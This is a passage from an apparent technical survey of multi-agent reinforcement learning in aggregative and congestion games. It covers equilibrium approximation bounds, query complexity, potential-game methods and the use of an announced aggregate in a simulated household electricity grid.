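The structure can still be useful when a swap test fails. Suppose ten of a hundred customers are factories that buy 0, 10 or 20 units, and the rest are households. Swapping "buys the maximum" and "buys nothing" between a factory and a household changes the total, and so the price, but swapping two households' purchases changes neither.

One remedy is to count actions separately for each type of agent. For household 1, the 89 other households have 4,095 possible count vectors and the ten factories have 66, which makes 270,270 combinations. If only the price matters, total demand in units is a much smaller aggregate, with just 379 possible values. Fukasawa handles types by attaching an agent's characteristics to its action, so the swap test exchanges "factory, 10 units" for "household, 2 units" as complete items.

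This remedy has the same weakness as the base-3 sum, so it helps only if there are few types. If the characteristics include the agent's name, each agent is its own type and the table again has one entry per joint action, so every reward passes the check.

An agent's type describes how it affects others, so agents of the same type can have different reward functions. Household 1's table is the same size whether or not its neighbours share its reward function. If all households do have the same reward function, they can share one table, which reduces the total in the simulated grid from 111,150 entries to 11,115.

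On a long power line, a heater next door may lower a household's voltage more than one at the far end, so each household needs its own weighted sum, like those of Ghaemi and colleagues. To test the weights, we change the neighbours' purchases while keeping the weighted sum fixed, and the reward should stay the same. For example, if the house next door has weight 1 and the one beyond it has weight 0.5, the first can buy one unit less and the second two units more. With m equally weighted neighbours, the sum has 2m + 1 values, but with unequal weights it can have up to 3^m. In that case, a smooth reward and a grid are the better choice.

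*Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with agents that are only nearly interchangeable. Its error bound has a sampling term, which shrinks like 1/√N as the number of agents N grows, and a term α, which measures how much the agents differ and does not shrink as agents are added.

### What an approximate fit costs

Few real rewards will pass every test exactly. Let $\hat r_i$ be an aggregative reward that differs from the true reward by at most δ for every agent, step, state and joint action. Let $\hat V_i$ be the values in the simplified game, which uses these rewards and the true transition rule. Any joint policy visits the same states with the same probabilities in the original and simplified games, so its values over H steps differ by at most Hδ.

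Now let π be an ε-approximate equilibrium of the simplified game, and let agent i deviate to $\pi_i'$:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}\le\hat V_i^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}+H\delta\le\hat V_i^{\pi}+\varepsilon+H\delta\le V_i^{\pi}+\varepsilon+2H\delta$$

So π is an (ε + 2Hδ)-approximate equilibrium of the real game. The argument works for Nash equilibria, CEs and CCEs. By the same steps, a policy within ε of the simplified game's team optimum is within ε + 2Hδ of the real game's team optimum. Kearns and Mansour prove the equilibrium bound for Nash equilibria in one-step games, with δ equal to the slope of the payoff times the width of a grid cell.

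In the simulated grid, δ = 0.01 adds 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the deviation gap, or one yuan per household per episode. With 48 half-hour periods, the same δ would add 0.96. Keeping the added gap at 0.1 would require an error of about 0.001 per step, which in the earlier example would take 240 cells instead of 25.

The factor of 2 is necessary because the simplified game may overestimate the value of the action an agent plays and underestimate the value of the alternative. The loss is often smaller, because only the average error along the paths of play under π and under the deviation matters. A bad fit at joint actions that neither reaches has no effect. In a one-step game, errors that shift the rewards of all an agent's own actions equally also cancel out. If household 4's purchases annoy household 1 for reasons unrelated to electricity, household 1's reward isn't aggregative, but its best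 purchase doesn't change. This exception doesn't apply to a team optimum, because the team also chooses what household 4 buys.

Agents may also misread the aggregate or ignore their own effect on it. Cummings and colleagues show that an agent that chooses the best action for the wrong value of the aggregate loses at most twice the amount by which the error can change its reward. With L = 0.25, misreading the average by 0.1 lowers the reward by at most 0.05. A household that treats the average over all households as fixed, although its own purchase is part of it, loses at most 0.05 with ten households and 0.005 with a hundred.

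## Find Nash equilibria when payoffs depend on an aggregate

When payoffs depend on an aggregate, the number of payoffs needed to find a Nash equilibrium can fall from exponential to polynomial in the number of agents. In a general one-step game with two actions per agent, an algorithm may need exponentially many payoffs to find even an approximate equilibrium. In an anonymous game, an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action. With N agents and a fixed number k of actions, such a game has only about N^k payoffs, so the algorithm can read all of them.

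If N = 100 households can each buy one unit or nothing, they have about 10^30 joint actions but only 2N² = 20,000 payoffs. Without noise, an operator that sets every purchase can observe all the payoffs in about 950 rounds. Although each round reveals a hundred payoffs, 200 rounds are not enough, because only one household can be the sole buyer in a given round. Observing every household's payoff from buying alone therefore takes a hundred rounds.

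### One agent hardly moves a random total

Suppose household 1 earns 1 if its fuse holds and 0 if it blows, and the fuse blows when 50 or more of the 99 neighbours buy. If exactly 49 neighbours are certain to buy, one more buyer lowers household 1's payoff from 1 to 0. If 98 of the neighbours instead decide by tossing fair coins, the last neighbour's choice matters only when exactly 49 of those 98 buy. This happens 8% of the time, so that choice changes household 1's expected payoff by 0.08.

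The same limit holds for any payoff between 0 and 1 that depends only on the number of buyers, even if the payoff jumps abruptly. The limit shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of households, and is 0.008 for ten thousand households. It requires the households' coin tosses to be independent, as they always are in a Nash equilibrium.

In some games this is enough to find an approximate equilibrium without any data. Goldberg and Turchetta consider games in which an agent's payoff depends only on the totals for the whole group, including that agent, as when all households care only about a shared fuse. A household that switches then changes the total by only one. If all hundred households choose by tossing fair coins, none can gain more than 0.09 by switching, whatever the payoffs are. The fuse may still blow half the time in this equilibrium.

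### A binary search for the number of buyers

When a household's own purchase also matters, Goldberg and Turchetta find an approximate equilibrium of a two-action game by forcing every household to randomise a little. Each household buys with probability either 1 − ζ (a likely buyer) or ζ (an unlikely buyer). If one household switches type, another's expected payoff changes by at most about 1/(ζ√N).

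The algorithm now looks for the right number of likely buyers. For a given number x, it counts how many households would prefer to be likely buyers if x of the others were. If no household would at x = 0, or every household would at x = 99, the search is over. Otherwise the count starts above x and ends at or below it, and a binary search takes about seven steps to find where it crosses. Households with a clear preference get the type they want, and the nearly indifferent ones are assigned so that the total comes out right. Some households then face one likely buyer more or fewer than the algorithm assumed, but the randomness makes this almost irrelevant.

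To estimate the payoffs, the algorithm simulates the coin tosses, queries every household's payoff from both actions at the resulting number of buyers, and averages over many draws. An accuracy of δ takes about log N/δ² draws. The final deviation gap is of the order

$$\zeta+\delta+\frac{1}{\zeta\sqrt N}$$

where the first term is the cost of the forced randomness and the last comes from the remaining influence of single households. Both equal $N^{-1/4}$ when $\zeta=N^{-1/4}$. With δ set to the same value, the algorithm needs about √N draws of N payoffs each, or $\tilde O(N^{3/2})$ payoffs out of 2N², and succeeds with probability at least 3/4.

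For ten thousand households, $N^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $N^{3/2}$ is a million, compared with 200 million payoffs in the whole game. But the Õ hides a factor of log²N, which is about 85 here and cancels most of the reduction. For a hundred households, reading every payoff is better. The method also can't reach a gap much smaller than $N^{-1/4}$, and it doesn't extend directly to three actions, because a binary search needs a single number to search over.

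If all households have the same payoff function, the search needs far fewer payoffs. Goldberg and Turchetta show that it then finds an exact equilibrium without forced randomness, using four payoffs per step, or about 28 in total for a hundred households.

### What remains expensive

One of their examples shows that the number of rounds needed to find an approximate equilibrium can depend on the kind of approximation. Each household earns ½ if it waits and 0 if it buys, except for one unknown household, which earns 1 if it buys while everyone else waits. In a well-supported equilibrium with a tolerance below ½, that household must buy and the others must wait. An operator can identify the household only by letting households buy alone, one after another, which takes about 50 rounds on average for a hundred households.

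An ordinary approximate equilibrium can be found without a search. If every household buys with probability 1%, there is only a 37% chance that everyone other than the special household waits. The special household therefore prefers to wait too, and no household can gain more than 0.005 by deviating.

Finding an exact equilibrium can require looking up a constant share of all 2N² payoffs. Goldberg and Turchetta prove this with a game in which half the agents want to join the majority and half want to join the minority. In every equilibrium, at least half the agents randomise, so the number of agents choosing each action can take at least N/2 values. An agent that randomises must be indifferent between its actions, and a change in any one of the corresponding payoffs would break that indifference. They also construct a three-agent game whose only equilibrium uses the irrational probability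 (√241 − 7)/12, about 0.71. An algorithm that outputs ordinary fractions must therefore allow some error.

Their lower bound for approximate equilibria is about N log N payoffs, even for randomised algorithms and for any tolerance below 1. The proof divides the agents into groups containing a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the total. Each group's best action depends on what all the larger groups do, so a query with a wrong guess about one group reveals nothing useful about the smaller ones. Each query settles about two more groups on average, and there are log₂ N groups. This bound is for well-supported equilibria, while the algorithm finds ordinary ones, so we don't know how close it is to optimal.

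### Enough data but a hard computation

For computing an approximate equilibrium once the payoffs are known, Goldberg and Turchetta credit Daskalakis and Papadimitriou with approximation schemes, which run in time polynomial in N for any fixed tolerance. The fastest they list for two actions takes

$$\mathrm{poly}(N)\cdot(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2(1/\varepsilon))}$$

steps, where the polynomial is at least of order N^7, or 10^14 for a hundred households. An earlier scheme relied on the fact that some approximate equilibrium always has a simple form. Either at most about 1/ε³ agents randomise, or all those that randomise use the same probabilities. This greatly reduces the number of candidates.

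Exact equilibria are harder to compute. Goldberg and Turchetta report that the problem is PPAD-complete for anonymous games with seven actions. Such a game has only about N^7 payoffs, so the obstacle is computation rather than the amount of data. They left open whether any algorithm for anonymous games runs in time polynomial in both N and 1/ε.

### Congestion games have a potential

Congestion games, where a driver's reward adds up over the roads on its route and each road's reward depends only on its load, have a further useful property. Cui and colleagues build on a function that tracks everyone's incentives at once, the potential:

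$$\Phi(\mathbf a)=\sum_{f}\sum_{j=1}^{n^f(\mathbf a)} r^f(j)$$

Here $n^f(\mathbf a)$ is the number of drivers on road f, and $r^f(j)$ is what each of them earns when there are j.

Suppose three drivers choose between two roads. Road A gives each driver a payoff of 9, 4 or 1 when one, two or three drivers take it, and road B gives 5, 3 or 1. If all three take A, each gets 1 and Φ = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. If one of them moves to B, that driver's payoff rises by 4, from 1 to 5, and Φ also rises by 4, to 9 + 4 + 5 = 18. Φ always changes by the same amount as the payoff of the driver who switches, because the switch removes from Φ what the driver was getting on the old road and adds what the driver gets on the new one.

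With F roads and rewards between 0 and 1 per road, Φ lies between 0 and NF. So if drivers take turns switching whenever they can gain more than ε, they stop after at most NF/ε switches, at an approximate Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium may not have the highest total reward. In the example, when two drivers are on A and one is on B, no driver can gain by switching alone, and the total reward is 4 + 4 + 5 = 13. One driver on A and two on B would earn 9 + 3 + 3 = 15.

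An aggregative reward doesn't guarantee a potential. In the game with two households and purchases of 0, 1 or 2 units, suppose household 1 buys nothing and household 2 buys one unit. Household 1 switches to one unit and gains 4. Household 2 switches to two units and gains 1. Household 1 then goes back to nothing and loses 1, and household 2 goes back to one unit and loses 6. Both households are back at their original purchases, so the gains and losses would add up to 0 if the game had a potential, but they add up to −2.

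### Learning the roads' rewards

Cui and colleagues' centralised algorithm, Nash-UCB, would suit a navigation app that tracks every driver. It estimates each road's reward and adds a bonus where it has little data. It then simulates drivers switching routes one at a time until they reach an equilibrium of the game with these optimistic rewards, and sends the real drivers along the resulting routes. The game still has a potential function with the bonuses added, so the switching always ends. The algorithm needs about NF²/ε² rounds if it receives each used road's reward separately (semi-bandit feedback) and N²F³/ε² if it receives only each driver's total (bandit feedback).

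In the decentralised algorithm, drivers see only their own rewards. The slope of Φ with respect to a driver's route probabilities is that driver's expected reward from each route. Each driver therefore increases the shared potential, without knowing it, by moving towards its best route. All drivers keep their probabilities fixed for several rounds, estimate the roads' rewards, and then take a small step towards their best routes. They explore in a way that makes the estimation error depend on the number of roads, not the number of routes.

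This algorithm doesn't protect a driver if other drivers don't follow it. Low regret would provide that protection, but on its own it leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023) combined low regret with convergence to a Nash equilibrium under semi-bandit feedback in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*. Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024) did the same under bandit feedback in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*.

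In the method of Dadi and colleagues, each driver explores only a small set of routes and uses their travel times to estimate those of all the others. Suppose a trip has two stages, each with a left and a right road. The time for right-right equals the time for left-right plus the time for right-left, minus the time for left-left, so a driver can estimate the fourth route from the other three. In road networks without cycles, the algorithm finds such a set in polynomial time. For general congestion games, its running time can be exponential in F.

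The drivers can also learn one at a time while the others keep their routes fixed. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) uses this approach to obtain a bound of N²F²/ε³ when total rewards are between 0 and 1. The bound becomes N²F⁵/ε³ on the scale of the other bounds, where each road gives a reward of up to 1. The last column of the table ignores constants and logarithms and assumes 100 drivers, 20 roads and ε = 1, which is 5% of the highest possible reward.

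| Method | Feedback | Who learns | Bound in rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Nash-UCB | each road | central operator | NF²/ε² | 40,000 |
| Cui and colleagues, Nash-UCB | total only | central operator | N²F³/ε² | 80 million |
| Cui, Zhang and Du | total only | one driver at a time | N²F⁵/ε³ | 32 billion |
| Panageas and colleagues | each road | all at once | N^6.5·F^7/ε^5 | 10^22 |
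| Cui and colleagues, decentralised | each road | all at once | N^12·F^9/ε^6 | 5 × 10^35 |
| Cui and colleagues, decentralised | total only | all at once | N^12·F^12/ε^6 | 4 × 10^39 |
| Dadi and colleagues | total only | all at once | N^13·F^13/ε^5 | 8 × 10^42 |

These drivers could have as many as 10^602 joint actions, so every bound is far below the number of rounds needed to try them all. But even a polynomial bound can be impractical when it reaches 10^35 rounds, and the theory does not yet establish whether fully decentralised training is practical. Dadi and colleagues give different exponents in their main theorem and their introduction. The table uses the theorem, which makes their bound smaller than the corresponding one by Cui and colleagues only if ε is below 1/(NF), or 1/2,000 here. With the introduction's exponents, N^13.5·F^9, their bound is already smaller at ε = 1.

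### When the last round has to be good

The results for Nash-UCB and for drivers who all learn at once guarantee a small expected deviation gap for the policies from a randomly chosen training round, but the policies from the final round may be worse. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) proves a bound for every round, including the last. The bound on the expected gap after t rounds shrinks like t^(−1/3), with factors polynomial in N and F. The proof requires that all drivers have the same possible routes and that each extra driver on a road strictly lowers the reward for using it.

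The difficulty arises with two drivers and two identical roads, where each driver's reward is minus the number of drivers on their road. Choosing roads by fair coin tosses is an equilibrium, but learners drift away from it. If driver 1 leans towards road A, driver 2 gains by leaning towards B, which pushes driver 1 further towards A. Michou and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each driver towards the average of everyone's probabilities. The penalty vanishes when all drivers behave alike, so it leaves the symmetric equilibrium in place. Drivers estimate the average from the number of others they meet on their own roads, so they don't need to communicate.

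The equilibrium they reach isn't always a good one. When the two drivers choose roads by coin toss, each has an average loss of 1.5. Always taking different roads is also an equilibrium, and it would give each a loss of 1. The penalty also does harm when others don't follow the algorithm. If driver 2 always takes A, driver 1 should always take B, but a penalty of strength ρ makes driver 1 take A with probability 1 − 1/ρ in the long run, which is half the time when ρ = 2.

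### Roads that change

Heavy traffic today can cause an accident that slows a road tomorrow. Cui and colleagues model this as an independent Markov congestion game, in which each road has its own state, and its next state depends only on its current state and its load, the number of agents using it. Both the reward and the transition rule depend on the other agents through these loads.

Twenty roads that can each be clear or blocked have about a million joint states, but only 40 individual ones. The centralised algorithm learns each road's transitions separately. If it sees every used road's reward, the leading term of its bound corresponds to about

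$$\frac{NH^4F^2\left(\sum_f S_f\right)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $S_f$ is the number of states of road f. The sum of 40 takes the place of the million joint states. The saving is in data, since a policy may still need a different action for each joint state.

Even if every step is a congestion game, the whole episode may not have a potential function. A driver's choice also affects which roads are blocked later, and drivers with different destinations may value this differently.

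### A potential without an aggregate

In a Markov potential game, a single function Φ tracks total rewards over the whole episode. Whenever one agent changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as Φ:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}-V_i^{\pi}=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi)$$

An aggregate isn't necessary, because every game with a shared reward qualifies, with Φ equal to the shared value, even if the reward depends on exactly which agent takes which action.

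Song and colleagues use the potential to turn the problem into a series of single-agent ones. All agents start with fixed policies. Each agent in turn then looks for a better policy while the others keep theirs, which takes about H³SA_i/ε² episodes because the learner has only its own actions to try. After everyone has had a turn, the agent with the largest improvement adopts its new policy, and the process repeats until no estimated improvement exceeds ε/2. Every adoption raises Φ, so there can be at most 4Φ_max/ε repetitions, where Φ_max is the highest possible value of Φ. The total is

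$$K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\Phi_{\max}H^3S\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i}{\varepsilon^3}\right)$$

If the ten households in the simulated grid shared one reward, Φ_max would be 5, and the bound for ε = 0.1 would be about 730 million episodes. With twenty households, this bound would double, while the 5.6 trillion episodes for a table of joint actions would grow by a factor of 59,049. Without a shared reward, Φ_max can be as large as NH, which can add another factor of N to the bound.

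Song and colleagues also prove that finding a deterministic equilibrium takes at least about H²∑A_i/ε² episodes, so the sum of the action counts is unavoidable for that goal. This leaves a gap between the 1/ε² in the lower bound and the 1/ε³ in the method's upper bound. Cui, Zhang and Du extend the method to large state spaces, again with a factor of 1/ε³.

Learning one at a time requires coordination, because nine households must keep their policies fixed while the tenth experiments. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*, let all agents learn at once from their own costs. They reduce the number of samples this kind of learning needs from order 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁵, which is still more than the 1/ε³ that Song and colleagues' method needs. Their bound also contains a factor that grows when the agents' policies rarely visit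 important states. Cui, Zhang and Du point out that such a factor can be arbitrarily large in earlier methods that don't explore.

Alatur, Barakat and He (2024) show in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* that with natural policy gradients, the number of policy updates grows with √N instead of N, where N is the number of agents. It also doesn't depend on how many actions the agents have. Natural policy gradients measure the size of a policy change by the relative change in action probabilities. Each update may take many episodes if the agents have to estimate their gradients from play.

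## Use the observed aggregate during training

Most aggregative Markov games have no known potential, so the methods above for Nash equilibria do not apply. V-learning does apply, and it finds a CCE even though each household uses only the state and its own reward. If the grid operator announces total demand after each period, the households have information that V-learning does not use.

Two algorithms from 2026 use the observed total during training. In March, Huang and colleagues used it to set how long households wait before updating their value estimates. In November, Huang and colleagues had each household also use the total to calculate what it would have earned from the purchases it did not make. Both algorithms find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), and a variant of the November algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium (CE).

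### Longer stages when demand fluctuates

Both algorithms build on the stage-based V-learning that Mao, Yang and colleagues introduced in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). There, a household updates its value estimate for a state only at the end of each stage, and each stage is 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. After a stage of L visits, the March algorithm multiplies the usual length of the next one by a factor λ that depends on demand:

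$$L_{\text{new}}=\left\lfloor\lambda\left(1+\tfrac1H\right)L\right\rfloor,\qquad \lambda=\lambda_{\min}+(1-\lambda_{\min})\,\min\{\mathrm{CV}/\mathrm{CV}_{\max},\,1\}$$

CV is the coefficient of variation of total demand during the stage (its standard deviation divided by its mean). The user chooses $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\mathrm{CV}_{\max}$. If demand fluctuates more, the next stage is longer, so the household averages over more visits before relying on the result.

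With H = 5, $\lambda_{\min}=0.92$ and $\mathrm{CV}_{\max}=0.2$, a stage of 100 visits is followed by one of 118 visits if the CV is 0.16, or 112 if it is 0.04. However much demand varies, the next stage has between 110 and 120 visits, so the adjustment is mild.

All households must base λ on the same total, including their own purchases, so that their stages end at the same visit. Otherwise, households would draw different old episodes from the shared seed when they replay the learned policy. Huang and colleagues describe agents that observe only the state and their own actions and rewards, but these agents also need the total, or a way to infer it from their rewards.

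Within a stage, the household picks its purchases with the bandit learner from Zimmert and Seldin's *Tsallis-INF* (2018). As in V-learning, the household divides each observed loss by the probability of the purchase it made, and adds the result to that purchase's total estimated loss Z(a). The new probabilities are

$$\pi(a)=\frac{4}{\eta^2\,(Z(a)-x)^2},\qquad \eta=\frac{2}{\sqrt n}$$

where n is the number of visits so far in the stage and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the household buys two units on its first visit and suffers a loss of 0.5. The estimated loss is 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5, and x is −1.5. The probability of buying two falls from 1/3 to 1/9, and the other two purchases rise to 4/9 each. With the same η, exponential weights would have cut the probability of buying two to about 2%.

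*Tsallis-INF* achieves the best possible rate of regret both when losses are drawn from a fixed distribution and when an adversary sets them, without requiring advance knowledge of which case applies. This is useful for a household whose neighbours may or may not still be changing their behaviour.

But the March algorithm has a rounding flaw. The first stage has H visits, so the next has ⌊λ(H + 1)⌋ visits, which is H again unless λ is exactly 1. In the grid, stages would stay at five visits until demand in some stage fluctuated by at least $\mathrm{CV}_{\max}$. The bonus after five visits is far above the highest possible value, so the household's estimates would never fall below their ceiling. The November algorithm fixes this by making each stage at least one visit longer than the last. It also restricts λ so that, apart from rounding, stages grow by at least 1/(2H), or 10% in the grid.

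The March proof also has a gap. Tsallis-INF's guarantee bounds pseudo-regret, which averages over the learner's random choices, but the proof uses it as a bound that holds with high probability in a single run. In the November version, Huang and colleagues switched to a variant of another learner, Exp3-IX, and proved a high-probability bound for it.

### What would another purchase have earned?

A household that knows the price formula and sees the total purchased has full feedback on immediate rewards, because it can compute what its bill would have been for any amount it could have bought. All the households chose at the same time, so the others would have bought the same amount whatever this one did.

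The household can't do the same for future rewards, because another purchase might have left the battery at a different level and the household doesn't know the transition rule. It still has only bandit feedback about those rewards.

The November algorithm therefore splits the loss into two parts. Let $H_h=H+1-h$ be the number of periods left, including the current one. The household computes the immediate loss of every purchase a, and the future loss g of the purchase it made:

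$$f(a)=\frac{1-r_{i,h}(s,a,\sigma(\mathbf a_{-i}))}{H_h},\qquad g=\frac{H_h-1-V_{h+1}(s')}{H_h}$$

It then adds these to its running totals:

$$Z(a)\leftarrow Z(a)+f(a)+\frac{\mathbb 1\{a=a_t\}\,g}{\pi(a)+\beta}$$

Here $a_t$ is the purchase it made, and the constant β prevents huge estimates for rarely chosen purchases.

The household also forecasts the immediate losses at its next visit. The forecast M(a) is simply the average of f(a) over the visits so far in this stage. The new probabilities are

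$$\pi(a)\propto\exp\big(-\eta\,[Z(a)+M(a)]\big)$$

Adding M(a) is equivalent to counting one more visit in advance, assuming its immediate losses will match the average. This helps if the neighbours' total is steady. When the stage ends, the household updates its value estimate, resets Z to zero, and starts the next stage with equal probabilities. The bonus in the value estimate grows with the squared forecast errors, so the household is less optimistic about states where demand was predictable.

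### Two visits by a household

We return to the household from the V-learning example, which has two periods and three possible purchases. We follow the first two visits of a longer stage, both to the same state in period 1, so $H_h=2$. For simplicity, we set η and β to 1.

On the first visit, the household buys two units and earns 0.6. From the announced total, it calculates that it would have earned 0.5 by buying one unit and 0 by buying nothing. The immediate losses of buying 0, 1 and 2 units are therefore 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. The next state is new and still has the highest possible value, 1, so the future loss is zero. Z and M both equal the immediate losses, and the new probabilities are 0.224, 0.369 and 0.408.

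On the second visit, the neighbours buy more. The household buys one unit, earns 0.3, and calculates that two would have earned 0.1. The next state has a value of 0.7, so the future loss is (2 − 1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.15. The household divides this loss by 0.369 + 1 and adds the result, 0.11, to the total for buying one unit.

| Purchase | Reward on visit 1 | Reward on visit 2 | Z after visit 2 | M after visit 2 | New probability |
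|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.300 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.391 |

Under V-learning, the household was most likely to buy nothing after the same two purchases, because it hadn't tried that yet. Now it knows, without trying it, that buying nothing is bad.

The household can't learn from the total which next states its purchases lead to, as the comparison between one and two units shows. One unit had higher immediate rewards over the two visits, 0.8 against 0.7. The household is still slightly more likely to buy two, because it has reached a disappointing next state only after buying one. It will have to buy two units several more times to find out whether that leads to better or worse states.

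To learn a CE, the household keeps a separate learner for each purchase, as in V-learning. On each visit it draws one of these learners at random, takes that learner's purchase and updates only that learner. The update still includes the immediate losses of all three purchases.

### What the household must know

The November algorithm assumes that each agent knows its own reward function and can recover the exact aggregate of the others' actions. Recovering it is easy for a sum but impossible for some other aggregates. A household doesn't need to know its neighbours' preferences, rewards or individual purchases.

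A household can realistically know its reward function if its reward is its own benefit minus a bill from a published tariff. Otherwise, it would have to learn a reward for each of the 57 combinations of its purchase and the neighbours' total in each state and period. The theorem doesn't cover learning these rewards.

Small errors in the total add a bounded amount to the deviation gap. In the simulated grid, rounding total purchases to the nearest kilowatt-hour shifts the computed price by at most 0.045 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A household never buys more than about 3.2 kilowatt-hours in a period, so its computed reward for each period is off by at most 0.14 yuan. If immediate losses are wrong by at most δ, regret rises by at most 2δ per step, so over five periods the rounding could add as much as 1.4 yuan to the gap.

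The common-aggregate requirement is harder to meet on a long power line, where each household needs its own weighted sum. Each household could still use its sum to compute the rewards that other purchases would have earned it, but the households would need a shared signal to keep their stages aligned.

### The bounds match those of ordinary V-learning

| Algorithm | What each agent needs besides the state and its own reward | Episodes for a CCE | Episodes for a CE |
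|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning (Jin and colleagues, 2021) | nothing | H⁵SA_max/ε² | H⁵SA_max²/ε² |
| Huang and colleagues, March 2026 | the aggregate | H⁵SA_max/ε² | no result |
| Huang and colleagues, November 2026 | the aggregate and its own reward function | H⁵SA_max/ε² | H⁵SA_max²/ε² |

All the bounds omit constants and logarithms. For a CCE of the grid with ε = 0.1, each gives the same 37 million episodes.

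In the abstract of their March paper, Huang and colleagues present "avoiding the curse of multiagents" as a result for aggregative games. The bound does avoid the curse, but not because of the aggregate. If we fix λ at 1, the algorithm ignores demand and becomes stage-based V-learning with a different bandit learner, and its bound stays the same. The stage lengths could just as well depend on a signal unrelated to the game. Huang and colleagues note that their bound matches earlier ones for general Markov games, and in November they state that they do not claim a better worst-case order.

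In general, observing the aggregate can't remove A_max from the bound either. A game in which households don't affect each other is also aggregative. Each household then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so the lower bound of about H³SA_max/ε² episodes still applies. In the standard hard cases, the best action can be identified only from the transition rule, so knowing the reward function doesn't help.

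### How large the proven gain is

Huang and colleagues prove a smaller bound on the error in each stage. In period 1 of the grid, the immediate loss accounts for at most a fifth of the total loss, and the rest remains under bandit feedback. With 20,000 episodes and a 1% probability of failure, the formula for the November algorithm gives a bound of about 116/√n after a stage of n visits, compared with about 131/√n for the same learner without the aggregate. Using the aggregate lowers the bound by 11%, so the household needs about a fifth fewer visits to reach the same bound.

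The household has full feedback in the last period because no periods follow it. The bound there is 29% lower and depends on the number of purchases only through a logarithm, so the aggregate helps most in one-step games. It helps much less in long episodes. With 48 half-hour periods, the bound in period 1 falls by only about 1%.

Most of this comes from knowing the immediate losses rather than forecasting them. Even perfect forecasts would lower the period 1 figure of 116 by only 0.4, although they would lower the bound in the last period by about a fifth.

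Huang and colleagues state the comparison with bandit feedback only for stages of more than 36·A_i·ι visits, where ι is the logarithmic factor in their bound. In the grid, this threshold is about 2,800 visits. With 20,000 episodes, the most common state in period 1 gets about 10,000 visits, and its longest completed stage has at most about 1,700. The corollary therefore doesn't apply to any stage of their experiment, though the formulas above still favour the November algorithm for shorter stages.

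### When the factor A leaves the error

The bound on the error per stage normally grows with the square root of the number of actions A. Huang and colleagues give a condition under which this factor disappears. The household needs a way to predict the value of the next state from the current state, its own purchase and the aggregate. For every possible next state s′, the prediction $\hat v$ must satisfy

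$$\big|V_{h+1}(s')-\hat v(s,a,\sigma(\mathbf a_{-i}))\big|\le H_h\,\rho,\qquad \rho\le\frac{c_0}{\sqrt A}$$

with a constant $c_0$ that does not depend on A. A modified algorithm then uses the prediction for all purchases and needs bandit feedback only for the prediction errors. If the condition held in every stage, the argument behind the main theorem would give about H⁵S/ε² episodes, without A_max.

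The condition is much stronger than it may appear. The prediction doesn't depend on s′ but has to be accurate for every s′, so all next states must have nearly the same value, with no two differing by more than 2H_hρ.

Huang and colleagues also show that the worst-case bound halves if the number of actions, A, is at least 13 and ρ is at most 0.1. The grid has only three actions, and it would also violate the limit on ρ. An unvisited state in period 2 has an estimated value of 4, the maximum for the four remaining periods, but a household actually earns about 1.8 over four periods on the simulation's rescaled rewards. Once the household has a good estimate for some other state, the two values differ by about 2.2, while ρ = 0.1 allows a difference of at most 1.

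In the grid, there may be an easier way to remove the factor. A fixed formula gives the next battery level from total purchases, total sales, the plant's output and the current level, and the weather doesn't depend on what anyone buys. If the operator published this formula and both totals, a household could compute which state each purchase it could have made would have led to. It would then have full feedback on the future as well, and its regret would depend on A only through log A. Neither paper assumes this much, but the operators of many engineered systems know the transition rules.

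### Two fishermen

The March experiment is a two-period fishing game with two agents. Each agent uses many nets (an effort of 5) or few (an effort of 3), and its reward depends on its own effort, the total effort and whether the fish stock is high or low. A high stock stays high with probability 1, 2/3 or 1/5 when the total effort is 6, 8 or 10. For the same totals, a low stock recovers with probability 1, 1/2 or 0.

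Huang and colleagues report that each agent's reward settles at about 19.2 to 19.5. Their algorithm earns more than independent Q-learners that ignore each other. They also compare it with a central controller that chooses both agents' actions.

This experiment can't show that an aggregate helps, because with two agents, each can work out the other's exact action from the total, and there are only four joint actions to try. Huang and colleagues report rewards but no deviation gap, so we don't know how close the agents came to a CCE. High rewards don't imply that they came close, because two fishermen who both hold back may earn a lot even though each could earn more by using more nets.

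### Ten households and a battery

Huang and colleagues run the November experiment on the simulated grid with ten households, five periods and 20,000 episodes, and repeat it with five random seeds. Five of the households value electricity more than the other five. After each period, the operator announces total purchases.

The experiment compares the CCE version of the algorithm with the same algorithm without the aggregate feedback, three other learning methods and a fixed rule. IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation) is a common policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. MASAC, a multi-agent actor-critic method, uses an aggregate as an input to its critics, namely the number of households of each type that chose each action. Double DQN is a form of Q-learning with neural networks. Under the fixed rule, households consume 4 kilowatt-hours when the public plant produces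 at least 17, and 2 otherwise.

The gaps in the table are in yuan and are ten times the reported figures, so the November algorithm's reported gap of 0.332 appears as 3.32 yuan. The ranges are standard deviations across seeds.

| Method | Final gap (yuan) | Average gap during training (yuan) | Reward per household (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November algorithm | 3.32 ± 0.06 | 3.43 | 12.87 ± 0.04 |
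| Same, without aggregate feedback | 3.72 ± 0.13 | 3.77 | 12.77 ± 0.11 |
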